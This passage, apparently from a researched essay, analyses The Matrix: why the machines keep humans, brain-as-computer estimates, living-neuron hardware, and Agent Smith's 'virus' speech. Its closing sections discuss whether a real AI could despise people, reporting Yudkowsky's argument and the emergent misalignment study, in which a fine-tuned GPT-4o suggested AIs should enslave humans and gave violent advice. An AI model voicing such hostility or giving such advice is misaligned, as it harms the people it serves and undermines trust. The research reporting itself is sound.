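The deleted scenes about the earlier candidates left many more traces. Laurence Fishburne, who plays Morpheus, and Joe Pantoliano, who plays the traitor Cypher, talked about the candidates in *Starlog* magazine in 1999, and Pantoliano brought them up again in a podcast in 2020. An assistant to the Wachowskis confirmed in *The Art of the Matrix* that the crew had shot Cypher's scene. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because actors remember scenes they have performed, while an idea the Wachowskis dropped in 1995 might never have reached an actor.

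### "Goliath"

Gaiman wrote "Goliath" to promote the film, and it appeared on the film's official website. Its narrator is a seven-foot bookkeeper in a London carpet warehouse in 1977. One day everything around him melts away. A man explains that a missile has hit 200,000 people whom the machines had wired together as a central processing unit, the part of a computer that carries out instructions. The machines switch to a backup, and the bookkeeper relives the previous twenty minutes.

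The missile came from aliens. The machines run the simulation at high speed to work out a response quickly, so ten years of the bookkeeper's life pass in 37 minutes. He begins to suspect the truth and tells his girlfriend, Susan, that people are processors or "cheap memory chips for some computer the size of the world". He says the dream keeps them happy and occupies the small part of their brains that the machines aren't using.

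The machines have also bred him to be a pilot, with faster reactions than ordinary people. They wake him, put him in a spacecraft and send him to destroy the alien ship, which he does. He learns only afterwards that they had not planned for his return. He asks to spend his last hour back in the simulation, and the machines let him.

In the story, the machines keep people alive because they need their brains, and the simulation keeps those brains content while they work. Matrix Resolutions' *Matrix Comics*, a detailed fan summary, adds that this explains why the machines don't use cows, whose brains are less capable. Its author thinks the bookkeeper's speech about memory chips "could very well be" what the Wachowskis originally had in mind for Morpheus, but cites no draft to support this guess.

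In his collection *Fragile Things*, Gaiman recalls reading a script before the film came out and then writing the story. But the studio wanted the story to promote a film that was about to open, so it probably sent him a late version, and the late versions had batteries. He may have read an earlier one, or somebody on the production may have told him about an abandoned idea. He may also have disliked the batteries as much as other people did and thought of something better.

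He also departed from the film in other ways. Matrix Resolutions points out that the rebels talk in real time with people inside the Matrix, which they couldn't do if a decade in there took 37 minutes. It also questions how the machines sent probes into space through the storms in the scorched sky. He added an alien war, so he could easily have added the processors himself.

### Viewers who had the same idea

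Viewers invented the processor premise themselves within ten days of the film's American release. Some of the earliest discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list, whose members were futurists hoping to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. On 10 April 1999, a member who signed himself Jim F. quoted another, Jason Plog, in *Re: Matrix Shmatrix*. Plog had described his own "protective rewriting" of the film, in which the battery becomes "some kind of handy processor". In his version, the Matrix keeps people's brains sane so that they can do useful processing for the AIs, which could do the work themselves but find humans conveniently available. He hoped a sequel would reveal this to Neo.

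Plog presents the idea as a fix, and nothing in the passage that Jim F. quotes suggests Plog thought it was the Wachowskis' real plan. His version also gives the machines a reason to run a simulation.

Jim F. replied that the batteries reminded him of Dan Simmons's novels *Hyperion* and *The Fall of Hyperion*, which came out about a decade before the film. In those books, people travel between worlds through a network of teleportation doors, largely a gift from the AIs. The AIs secretly live inside the network and use processing capacity from the brains of everyone who travels through it. Jim F. considers this harmless, though nobody has agreed to it. But one faction of AIs finds free humans too unpredictable and has devised a parasite that slowly destroys their minds while keeping their brains alive as processors. The machines in *The Matrix* also keep people captive but go to great lengths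 to keep their minds active.

Jim F. thought the screenwriters might have borrowed Simmons's idea in a "dumbed-down" form that a movie audience would grasp more easily. This is very close to the popular story that the Wachowskis replaced human processors with batteries for the audience's sake, except that his version takes the processors from Simmons's novels instead of an early draft. There is no sign that the later rumour grew out of his post, but people could have arrived at it in the same way, by feeling that batteries must be a simplified version of something cleverer.

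In November 2000, Brian Atkins, director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked, suggested a more desperate motive in *Re: Matrix*. He was replying to a message in which Yudkowsky had called the battery idea silly. Atkins proposed that the AIs had spread the idea as a cover story. Their minds might not be "turing computable", meaning that no ordinary computer could run them, however powerful. The AIs would then have to run on human neurons, and killing the people in the pods would kill the machines too. He reasoned that the AIs would not tell such a silly story unless they were in a difficult situation.

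The machines would have good reason to lie if they needed to hide a weakness. But Morpheus says the machines existed before the pods and ran on solar power, so their minds must once have run on something other than captive brains. The theory also fits badly with *The Matrix Reloaded*, which came out three years later. If Atkins were right, the Architect's threat to let humanity die would be either a bluff or a threat to kill the machines too.

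The idea came up repeatedly. One of Brotherton's readers claims that ever since he first saw the film, in a cinema, he has assumed the AIs were using the brain's processing power and Morpheus was either wrong or speaking in an analogy. August came up with "organic CPUs" in October 2009 and wrote a replacement speech in which Morpheus explains that the brain can imagine and create in ways that silicon can't, and that the machines need people "so they can evolve". August, a professional screenwriter, quoted from the script in his piece, but he presents the processors as his own improvement and never mentions an earlier draft.

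The Wachowskis may still have had the idea first. If Plog could think of it within ten days of the film's release, two writers could certainly have thought of it in five and a half years. They were also reading about related ideas. GameSpot reports that they made Reeves read three books before he opened the script, including Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, which is about machines becoming more like living things. But the posts show that the belief could have spread even if no draft contained the idea.

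### What would settle it

The 1994 draft is the best place to look. If Morpheus already holds up a battery in it, the popular story is wrong in its usual form, though the Wachowskis might still have considered processors before they began writing. If he talks about brains instead, the story is right about the change, and the 1996 draft would help to date it. If neither draft mentions processors, they could still have appeared in a version between the two, but it would be hard to call them the original idea.

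Even an early draft that used people as processors wouldn't show that the idea was dropped because someone found it too confusing. The Wachowskis might have changed it because a battery was a good visual prop for Morpheus, or because they wanted the machines to consume people literally. Finding out would require the studio's notes on the script, or an account from the Wachowskis, Mattis or an executive who was there.

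## Would human brains be useful as computers?

Human brains would be more useful to the machines as computers than human bodies would be as batteries. A captive always gives back less energy than the machines supply as food, but no law of physics prevents a brain from doing computation that is worth more to them than the food. The hard part is getting the brain to work on the machines' problems.

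### Operations per watt

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to Geo News' *Australian researchers teach brain cells to play 'Doom'* (2026). How much computing it does with that power is far less certain. Computing speed is usually measured in arithmetic operations per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the speed a computer would need to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations per second would be enough, and finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

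That range covers a factor of 10,000 because nobody knows which details of the brain matter. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. If each synapse passes on one signal a second, and a computer can imitate the effect of a signal with one operation, the computer needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. It needs 10¹⁶ if the chemistry inside the synapse matters and each signal takes a hundred operations. Neuroscientists can't yet settle this because they can record only a limited number of neurons at a time. The roundworm *C. elegans* has just 302 neurons, and neuroscientists have had a map of its connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

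Thermodynamics sets a rough upper limit on how much computing a brain can do. Under Landauer's principle, a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, the smallest unit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts are enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations a second, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

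Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the reduced precision that AI models use. It draws up to 700 watts, according to The Straits Times' *Forget silicon chip servers, Singapore's newest data centre needs to be fed*. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, one chip matches one brain but uses 35 times as much power. But the machines must also keep the rest of the body alive, which brings the total to about 100 watts, and growing a captive's food under lamps takes about 2,000 watts. The table gives the brain's operations per watt as a multiple of the chip's.

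| Operations per second to match a brain | Brain alone (20 W) | Whole body (100 W) | Body with lamp-grown food (2,000 W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.0035 |
| 10¹⁵ | 35 | 7 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3,500 | 700 | 35 |

On the middle estimate, the power needed to grow food outweighs the brain's efficiency advantage. The machines would get about three times as much computing if they used the lamps' electricity to run chips instead. On the highest estimate, brains would do far more computing than chips on the same power. Servers need power for more than their chips, which slightly favors brains, but chips newer than the H100 do more computing per watt.

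The pod's equipment and the Matrix also need power. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human senses gather about a billion bits a second, and the machines have to replace that stream with a convincing fake for every captive. Nobody knows how much computing this would take, but the machines would have to subtract it from whatever the brains supply.

The table also overstates how useful brains would be. Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to imitate a brain, not the work a brain can do on request. Most people need a minute or so with pencil and paper to multiply two five-digit numbers. Brains could compete only at tasks they are good at, such as understanding speech or making plans, and only if the machines lacked software for those tasks. The machines evidently have that software, since Smith and the Architect talk and plan well.

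### Getting answers out of a brain

A brain's computing power would be useless to the machines unless they could direct it. A chip runs whatever program its owner loads, but a living brain is already running a person's body and mind. Its "program" consists largely of the connections between its neurons, which also hold that person's memories and skills, so the machines couldn't simply load another one alongside it.

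Neurons are also slow. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, typically fires a few times a second, while an H100 goes through more than a billion cycles a second. The brain makes up for this by having billions of neurons work at once. That helps with recognising a face, but not with a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

Slow output is another problem. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the letters before it make it easy to guess. The rate is similar for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 65 bits, and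 one record-holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, which is 12 bits a second. Some tasks have higher rates, such as reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, but all are far slower than a computer.

At 10 bits a second each, 8 billion captives would produce 80 billion bits a second. A typical American home can download 262 million bits a second, according to Zimmer (2024) in *The New York Times*, so about 300 homes could receive the captives' combined output.

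A small output can still be valuable. Checking a mathematical proof may take months of thought, even though the answer, correct or incorrect, is a single bit. At ten bits a second, people couldn't supply bulk data, but they could supply rare, good answers.

The figure also describes what people do through their bodies, but the machines have a cable into every captive's brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person, and that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits a second. The machines could tap such signals long before they turned into behaviour.

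Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, hopes that a direct link to a computer will be faster than using fingers, but Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, because people pursue only one train of thought at a time. Their prediction, however, is about someone trying to express his thoughts. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes the brain states a computer can detect from those a person has chosen to express. A patient who speaks through an implant has to confirm what the computer detects, because he may think of a word without wanting to say it. The machines could skip that step, since they don't need a captive's approval. Jiang leaves open whether the brain contains a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that nobody has measured.

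The film suggests a very fast link in the other direction, since the rebels teach Neo kung fu in a matter of hours by loading it into his brain. Jiang doubts that anyone could install such skills directly, because they depend on practice with a particular body.

Even with a perfect link, it isn't obvious what the machines would want to read from a human brain. The fastest known signals in the brain come from the senses, and machines can process images themselves. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories using 650,000 artificial neurons, the same number as in a few square millimetres of cortex.

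Brains seem to have spare capacity for use as memory, which is one of the uses the bookkeeper in "Goliath" suspected. Zheng and Meister calculate that the synapses could store at most 50 terabytes, while a person who memorised at championship speed for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. But two large hard drives can also store 50 terabytes without needing food, on about as much power as a brain uses.

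### Neurons on chips

Engineers have begun to use living neurons outside the human body as hardware. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs taught 800,000 brain cells in a dish to play *Pong* within five minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *Neurons over silicon*. In this video game, a paddle returns a ball. Electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and random noise after a miss. Over time their activity changed in ways that produced more hits.

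Cortical Labs has since turned the experiment into a product, the CL1, and shipped the first 115 in 2025. Jacobs's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* describes a box in which 59 electrodes connect human neurons to a computer and a life-support system keeps the neurons alive for up to six months. By May 2026 about 200,000 cells had learned to play the shooting game *Doom*, though not well. At first their character walked into walls and shot at them. The cells got better at hitting enemies, but Geo News reports that the cells can't yet produce consistent, programmable results.

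In July 2026 a rack of 20 CL1s went live at the National University of Singapore, where technicians feed the cells every three days. The Straits Times reports at least 200,000 neurons per unit, but IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports about 800,000, which would make 16 million in the rack, roughly as many as a frog has. The company runs another 120 units in Melbourne and has about 20 paying customers there.

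The partners promote the rack as a way to save electricity, but IO+ points out that nobody has published benchmarks comparing it with ordinary servers. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) notes that the announcement contained no energy figures. The company's founder, Hon Weng Chong, concedes that silicon is far better at fast, precise and repeatable calculation, but he sees a role for neurons where data is scarce and conditions keep changing.

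In October 2026 Cortical Labs presented a system of 15 linked CL1s, which had to guide a virtual character across a grid. Xataka's *Alguien ha conectado quince "minicerebros" neuronales formando una mente colmena* reports that the linked cultures reached almost 80 percent of the maximum score, against 40 percent for the best single culture and 32 percent for a conventional learning program. The company hasn't specified which program it used. In tests it has documented in more detail, the opponent had eight artificial neurons, and after a few games the cultures beat it only 18 to 25 percent of the time. Ferrante Neri, a professor of machine learning who took no part in the work, calls the results promising evidence that the cultures can learn from limited experience.

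The same documentation shows how hard it is to direct living cells, even in cultures that start with no memories or habits. The company tried about 1,300 combinations of electrical settings over more than 4,000 hours, and only 12 made the cultures learn consistently. CNews' *Создан робот на основе искусственных человеческих нейронов* (2026) quotes Johnson Zhou, an engineer at the company, as saying that growing neurons on silicon isn't enough, because the team also has to find reliable ways to interact with and train them.

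The CL1's power use is one argument for keeping whole people. It uses about 25 watts to support 800,000 neurons at most, while a resting body supports 86 billion on about 100 watts. The CL1 therefore needs about 27,000 times as much power per neuron. Much of that power probably runs equipment that could serve far more cells, so the gap should shrink in larger systems. Still, a body is much better life support than anything engineers have built, and it lasts for decades.

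### Why bother with the Matrix?

If the machines had solved all these problems and could run any program on a human brain, they would have no use for the person in it. They could erase the person, or prevent one from developing, and use the whole brain for their own work. They would then have nobody to deceive, so they could switch off the Matrix and do without the Agents.

The films suggest that the machines could run programs on human brains. In *The Matrix Reloaded*, Smith copies himself into the mind of a rebel called Bane and controls Bane's body in the real world. If one program can take over a brain that completely, the machines could put their own programs into the brain of every human in the pods.

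One defence is that a brain stays healthy only if the person experiences a life. Plog suggested something similar in 1999, when he supposed that the Matrix keeps people's brains sane enough for processing. Experience does shape brains. Zheng and Meister describe experiments in which kittens raised among vertical stripes developed differently wired visual areas. But this shows only that a brain needs varied input, which the machines could provide without simulating everyday life. Living a simulated life would also occupy much of each brain, leaving less for the machines to use.

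A better defence is that the useful computation could be people's own thinking rather than arbitrary programs run on their brains. August, for example, suggests that people can imagine things the machines can't. To develop that ability, people need a world to learn about, other people to argue with and something to want, so the machines would have to provide a life to get the thoughts. The slow output would hardly matter, because whatever the captives say or write passes through the simulation, where the machines can read it without decoding neurons.

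For this to work, people would have to produce ideas that the machines can't produce themselves, or can't produce as efficiently. *Reloaded* offers a little support for this. The Architect admits that he couldn't get the Matrix to work until an intuitive program, created to study the human psyche, stumbled on the solution. The machines lacked something human, but they got it by writing that program.

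The captives would also have to be thinking about problems that matter to the machines. Neo writes software for a company in 1999, on computers about two centuries out of date. The machines could disguise their own problems as his assignments, but nothing in the film suggests they do. If they kept people for their new ideas, they would presumably teach them newer science. They would also have a reason to keep someone as curious as Neo, but they flush him down a waste chute when he wakes up.

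## Does Agent Smith's speech explain the captivity?

Agent Smith's speech explains why he wants to leave the Matrix, but not why the machines keep people in it. He calls humanity a virus, so contempt for us seems a simpler motive to anyone who doubts that the machines use people as batteries or processors. But his biology is mostly wrong, and even if it were right, it would be a reason to get rid of people.

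### The interrogation

The Agents have captured Morpheus and given him a serum meant to make him reveal the access codes to Zion. The film cuts back to the interrogation several times, and Smith's manner changes as the serum keeps failing. At first he is almost courteous, admiring the Matrix and comparing humanity to the dinosaurs, which had their time and were replaced.

He then tells Morpheus about what he calls a revelation, which he had while trying to classify the human species. He says that every other mammal instinctively reaches an equilibrium with its surroundings, but humans move into an area, multiply until they have used up every natural resource, and can then survive only by spreading to another area. He says the only other organism that does this is a virus, and concludes, "You are a plague, and we are the cure."

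Smith then orders the other two Agents out of the room. WhatCulture's *10 Amazing Character Moments In The Matrix Trilogy* notes that he also removes his earpiece, which connects him to them. He promises to be honest and says he hates "this zoo, this prison", can't stand the smell, and feels that humans have somehow infected him. Once the machines have destroyed Zion, they will no longer need him in the Matrix, so the codes in Morpheus's head are his way out.

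Smith's virus passage and his confession are separate speeches, though they are easy to remember as one. He presents the virus passage, a theory about humans, in front of his colleagues. He then sends them away so that they don't hear the confession, which is a complaint about his job. Ballor's *The Matrix anthropology* quotes the two passages one after the other, as if Smith had carried on talking.

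### Do other mammals live in equilibrium?

Humans are mammals because of their ancestry, and they have the usual features, such as hair and milk. How they treat their surroundings doesn't affect that classification. Smith is also wrong about other mammals. Some breed less when crowded, but no general instinct keeps a species in balance with its food supply. A population stays level when deaths from hunger, predators, disease and bad weather roughly match births, and it grows if most of those causes of death disappear.

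That happened on St Matthew Island, a remote island of 128 square miles in the Bering Sea. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 young reindeer there as a food reserve for the men at a radio station, then abandoned the station. The island had no wolves, and people hunted the reindeer only on occasional visits. The biologist David Klein described the herd's history in a 1968 study, which appears in Lee's *Note to File* (2023). There were about 1,350 reindeer in 1957 and 6,000 in the summer of 1963, so the herd had doubled about every two and a half years since 1944. When Klein returned in 1966, he found 42 live reindeer and a great many skeletons.

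The bones had no fat left in their marrow, a sign that the animals had starved. Klein dated the deaths to the winter of 1963–64, when nearby weather stations recorded their deepest snow in 20 years. By then the reindeer had eaten almost all the lichen, their main winter food, and adults weighed around 40 percent less than in 1957. Klein concluded that food, combined with the weather, had limited the herd. The only male survivor was probably unable to reproduce, according to UAF Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*, and the herd eventually died out.

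The reindeer may not have simply eaten themselves to death, as people often say. Miller, Barry and Calvert re-examined Klein's data in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* and found an error in the evidence that the herd's growth had been slowing. Klein reported that calves per 100 cows fell from 75 in 1957 to 60 in 1963, but the 75 apparently came from a small sample that he had earlier rejected as biased. The better estimate for 1957 was also 60. A herd running out of food should have declined over several years, but this one was still growing fast when it lost 99 percent of its members in a single winter. Miller and colleagues therefore blame the weather, though they accept that the loss of lichen would soon have caused serious trouble.

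Smith is wrong on either account. If Klein is right, the reindeer did what Smith says only humans and viruses do, except that they had no other area to spread to. If Miller and colleagues are right, the reindeer were still breeding at full speed just before the disaster and showed no sign of an instinct to stop.

Predators don't keep a balance by instinct either. In *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska*, Klein describes two pairs of wolves that arrived in 1960 on an island full of deer. Within four years there were 13 wolves and far fewer deer. By 1968 only one wolf was left, and the remaining deer lived in rough or densely overgrown places.

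### Do viruses behave as Smith says?

Viruses don't all follow one pattern. The myxoma virus is a good test because biologists have tracked it for over 70 years in Australia's rabbits, which behaved much as Smith says humans do. After European settlers brought them, they multiplied and spread across much of the continent. In 1950 Australian scientists released the virus to control them, and it killed tens or even hundreds of millions of rabbits within months.

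The original strain of myxoma virus killed 99.8 percent of the rabbits it infected, according to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022). But it killed them in 10 to 12 days, which left mosquitoes and fleas little time to carry it to the next rabbit. Strains that killed more slowly spread better, and soon most of the virus in the wild belonged to strains that killed 60 to 95 percent of infected rabbits. According to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, the virus stayed deadly because rabbits' immune systems could control the weakest strains, so moderately weakened ones spread best.

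The rabbits then evolved resistance, and by the 1990s the virus had evolved new ways to overcome it. Some of the later strains killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original had, so the full history doesn't suggest that viruses evolve to coexist with their hosts. When Kerr and colleagues tested five strains from 2012 on rabbits without resistance, three killed every animal and one was much milder than the rest. The same virus seems to do little harm to its original hosts, rabbit-like animals in the Americas.

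A virus can therefore devastate one species and barely trouble another, and its deadliness can fall and rise again within a few decades. Smith's comparison also fits the Australian case badly, because people there released a virus as the cure for a plague of mammals.

### What remains of the charge

Smith has a point about the scale of the damage. Humans have escaped many of the limits that hold other mammals back. They have killed off or driven away most of their predators, can treat many diseases, and grow far more food than they could gather. Much of this has harmed other species. In 2018 the biologist Yinon Bar-On and his colleagues estimated that wild mammals make up only about 4 percent of the total mass of mammals on Earth, and that humans and their livestock make up the rest.

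Smith's least convincing claim is that humans multiply until nothing is left. World population growth has slowed from about 2 percent a year in the mid-twentieth century to about 1 percent, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Doctor's diagnosis for the Earth* (2022). That lengthens the doubling time from about 35 years to about 70. Growth slowed mostly because people had fewer children, many of them by choice and in countries with plenty to eat, and not because of famine. The reindeer of St Matthew never limited their numbers this way. Slower growth doesn't end the pressure on other species, since each person may consume more, but it is much closer to the restraint that Smith credits to every mammal except us.

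### Humanity as a disease

Smith's insult already had a long history in 1999. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote of "the cancer of population growth" in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*. In the 1970s the Canadian environmentalist David Suzuki called humans "maggots", according to Mind Matters' *Humanity is Not a Terminal Illness* (2023), and the broadcaster David Attenborough has called humanity a plague on the Earth.

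Warren Hern, a Colorado physician, has developed the comparison with cancer in the most detail, and he means it as a diagnosis. In *Is Humanity a Cancer on the Planet?* (2023), he lists the signs he thinks humanity shares with a malignant tumour: rapid, uncontrolled growth; invasion and destruction of whatever is next to it; spread to distant places; and loss of differentiation, which in a tumour means that the cells lose their specialised form. He proposes renaming the species *Homo ecophagus*, "the man who devours the ecosystem".

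*How many times has the human population doubled?* (Hern, 1999) compares human population growth with that of a tumour, which it says kills its host after its cells have doubled 37 to 40 times. Hern estimated that, at the growth rates of the time, humans would reach that many doublings within 200 to 400 years. But 37 doublings of a single individual would make about 137 billion people. The population today is a little over 8 billion, or nearly 33 doublings, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The threshold also has no obvious meaning for a planet, because it depends on the size of a cell relative to a human body, and people aren't in the same proportion to the Earth.

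Hern's answer to the slowdown is that a cancer's growth also slows shortly before the patient dies. This is weak evidence, because healthy growth slows too. A child grows fast and then stops, and so does a population that settles at a level its surroundings can support. A doctor can't tell cancer from healthy growth by the shape of the curve.

Mind Matters calls the cancer comparison "deep misanthropy", which may be a fair description of its tone but doesn't show that it is false. Hern himself provides a better objection when he admits that humans can't kill the biosphere, the "host" in his comparison, though they could change it so much that they and many other species can't survive. He also presents his diagnosis as a hypothesis that humanity could still refute, because people can think and "decide not to be a cancer". The writer Oliver "Buzz" Thomas, whom Ballor quotes alongside Smith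 in *More Matrix Anthropology*, notices the same difference but draws the opposite moral, saying that cancer at least has an excuse because it has no brain.

Hern's remedy is also very different from Smith's. He recommends birth control, conservation and voting for politicians who take climate change seriously, which make sense only if humanity is worth saving and can help solve the problem. Somebody can therefore accept all of Smith's diagnosis without wanting to conquer or imprison anyone.

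### Why breed a plague?

If Smith were right about humans and every machine agreed with him, the captivity would be harder to explain. People who think rats are a plague poison them, block up their holes or move house, whereas the machines shelter and feed billions of humans for life.

Laboratories grow dangerous viruses, and two still keep samples of smallpox decades after doctors eradicated the disease. But they keep the samples for research, and only as much as they need. If the machines kept people for a similar reason, that reason, not Smith's contempt for humans, would explain the pods.

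The best case for Smith is that the pods are a quarantine. Captives can't cut down forests or spread to new areas, so confining them might protect the planet from what Smith calls a disease. However, if the machines stopped growing new humans, the last captive would die of old age within about a century, and the machines wouldn't have to fight anyone in the pods. Instead they keep growing more, which uses a lot of energy. There also isn't much left to protect, since the sky is black and the surface is in ruins.

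The machines probably don't keep people alive to punish them. Simulating ordinary life in 1999 would be a strange way to punish them, and Smith says the machines designed the first Matrix to make everyone happy. Few of the captives know they are captives, so hardly anyone could recognize the simulation as a punishment.

Smith's comparison of humans with dinosaurs is more apt than he realises, because birds are descended from dinosaurs and humans keep more than 20 billion chickens. Some farmers may despise their chickens, and contempt probably makes it easier to keep an animal in a small cage, but farmers keep chickens for meat and eggs. Similarly, contempt could explain why the machines feel no guilt about the pods, but they would still need another reason to build them.

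Smith's plans fit this pattern. He feels more disgust for humans than any other machine in the film does, and he responds by trying to get away from them. He never says he wants to keep them. He wants to destroy Zion because that would end his assignment, and the billions of people in the pods could then stay there without him.

### Smith and the other machines

Smith's speech is also weak evidence of what the other machines think. The virus theory is his own "revelation", and he doesn't claim that anyone else accepts it. The other Agents are still in the room when he explains it and don't contradict him, which suggests that the machines tolerate such talk but not that they agree with it. He is also interrogating a prisoner whose mind he wants to break, and insulting the prisoner's whole species might be part of the technique.

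Smith probably means the confession, because he carefully hides it from the other Agents. When they return, one asks, "What were you doing?", and the other realises that Smith, without his earpiece, doesn't know about the attack on the building that began Morpheus's rescue. An Agent who shared the official view of humans would not need to cut himself off to express it. Perhaps the machines don't object to hating humans and would mind only that Smith wants to abandon his post. In that case, the scene gives no evidence of why they built the pods.

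In the sequels, Smith no longer serves the machines. After Neo defeats him in the first film, he stops being an Agent and begins to copy himself onto other people and programs. By *The Matrix Revolutions* he has taken over almost everyone in the Matrix, multiplying much as he accused humans of doing. The machines can't stop him, so they agree to peace with Zion in return for Neo's help in destroying Smith.

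## Could a real AI despise people?

Some language models have already talked about people the way Smith does. There is no good evidence that any of them feels contempt, but an AI could do great harm without feeling it. Years before such models existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky used Smith's disgust as an example of how people misjudge AI.

### The look on Smith's face

Yudkowsky (2006) discusses Smith in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter that came out in 2008. Smith is cool and expressionless at first, but when he tells Morpheus how much humans repel him, his face takes on the expression that people in every known culture use for disgust. Yudkowsky thinks a real AI would have no reason to make that face, and his argument starts with genetics.

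A complicated trait can evolve only if nearly every member of the species has the parts it depends on. Suppose a useful trait needs ten genes to work together, and half the population has each one. Only one individual in 1,024 (2 to the tenth power) will have all ten, so the trait will hardly ever help anyone and natural selection can't favour it. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Emotions also depend on complicated machinery, which is why, Yudkowsky argues, all humans have joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions.

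Because people share this machinery, they can predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place. That worked well for our ancestors, since every powerful intelligence they met was human. It fails with anything built differently, but people do it anyway and expect human traits in things that aren't human, which is called anthropomorphism. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose participants firmly believed God could be in many places at once. But when they retold stories about God rescuing people, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group made the same mistake, though less strongly, about a fictional supercomputer called Uncomp whose sensors covered the whole Earth.

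An AI shares no evolutionary history with us. Yudkowsky pictures all possible minds as a huge map with humans in a tiny circle in one corner, and says that two AI designs could differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. Disgust probably evolved to keep animals away from rotten food and infection. Smith complains about the smell of humans, but he is a program, and rotten food can't make him sick.

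Smith could not have reasoned his way to disgust just by studying what humans do. The facts about human damage to the planet would repel an AI only if it already cared about the planet or already had a capacity for disgust, and its designers or its training would have to supply one or the other. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about old pulp magazines, whose covers showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artist might explain that a giant insect wants a human woman because it has discovered how much nicer soft skin is than a shell, but an alien that likes shells has no reason to change its taste.

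In a talk that also appeared in print in 2006, Yudkowsky compares the mistake to belief in the thunder god Thor. A mind capable of anger is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, but an angry god sounds like a simple explanation for lightning because people get angry without effort. "The machines hate us" sounds simple for the same reason.

A partial defence of the film is that agents have to pass for human inside the Matrix, so the machines may have given them human expressions as a disguise. That would explain Smith's facial expressions, but not his confession to Morpheus, which he makes in private to someone who already knows he isn't human.

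The physicist Max Tegmark uses the speech differently. Quotewise, a collection of quotations, credits him with a passage that introduces the virus speech by saying that Smith "articulates this sentiment". The site doesn't name the book, but the passage seems to come from *Life 3.0* (2017), where Tegmark considers why an AI might eliminate humanity. He can quote Smith without assuming that an AI would feel disgust, because an AI could coldly judge that the planet would be better off without humans and act on that. It would still need a reason to care about the planet, so Yudkowsky's question about where such a concern would come from applies here too.

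### Contempt in the training data

Language models have changed the answer to that question. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining. Developers then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant.

To predict the next line of a villain's speech, a model has to capture how contemptuous people talk. It can do this without an evolutionary history because it learns from text written by people who have one. Yudkowsky's space of possible minds is still huge, but developers have been building machines that imitate the writing of human minds, which occupy a small part of it.

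A language model has plenty of contempt to imitate. Writers compared humanity to cancer, maggots and plagues before Smith did or independently of him, and transcripts of his speech are all over the web. If a language model called humanity a virus, it would be repeating what humans say about themselves rather than revealing how they look to a machine.

The same text also contains many kind people, and assistant training is supposed to make the model behave like them. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that a little more training could easily undo this.

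### The insecure code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o by giving the finished model extra training on a small set of 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws. They then asked the model about other things.

*Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's press notice for the version of the study in *Nature*, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80 percent of the time, as it had been trained to do. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AIs should enslave humans. Some of its other answers contained bad or violent advice. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broadly hostile or harmful behaviour that appears in a language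 model after training on a narrow bad task.

They also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, so the extra training alone wasn't to blame. Fine-tuning on insecure code also had no such effect when the examples presented the code as educational. The second result is more revealing because the model still learned to write flawed code. The difference lies in what the examples imply about whoever is answering. Someone who slips flawed code into another person's project is careless or malicious, but supplying it for a lesson is helpful.

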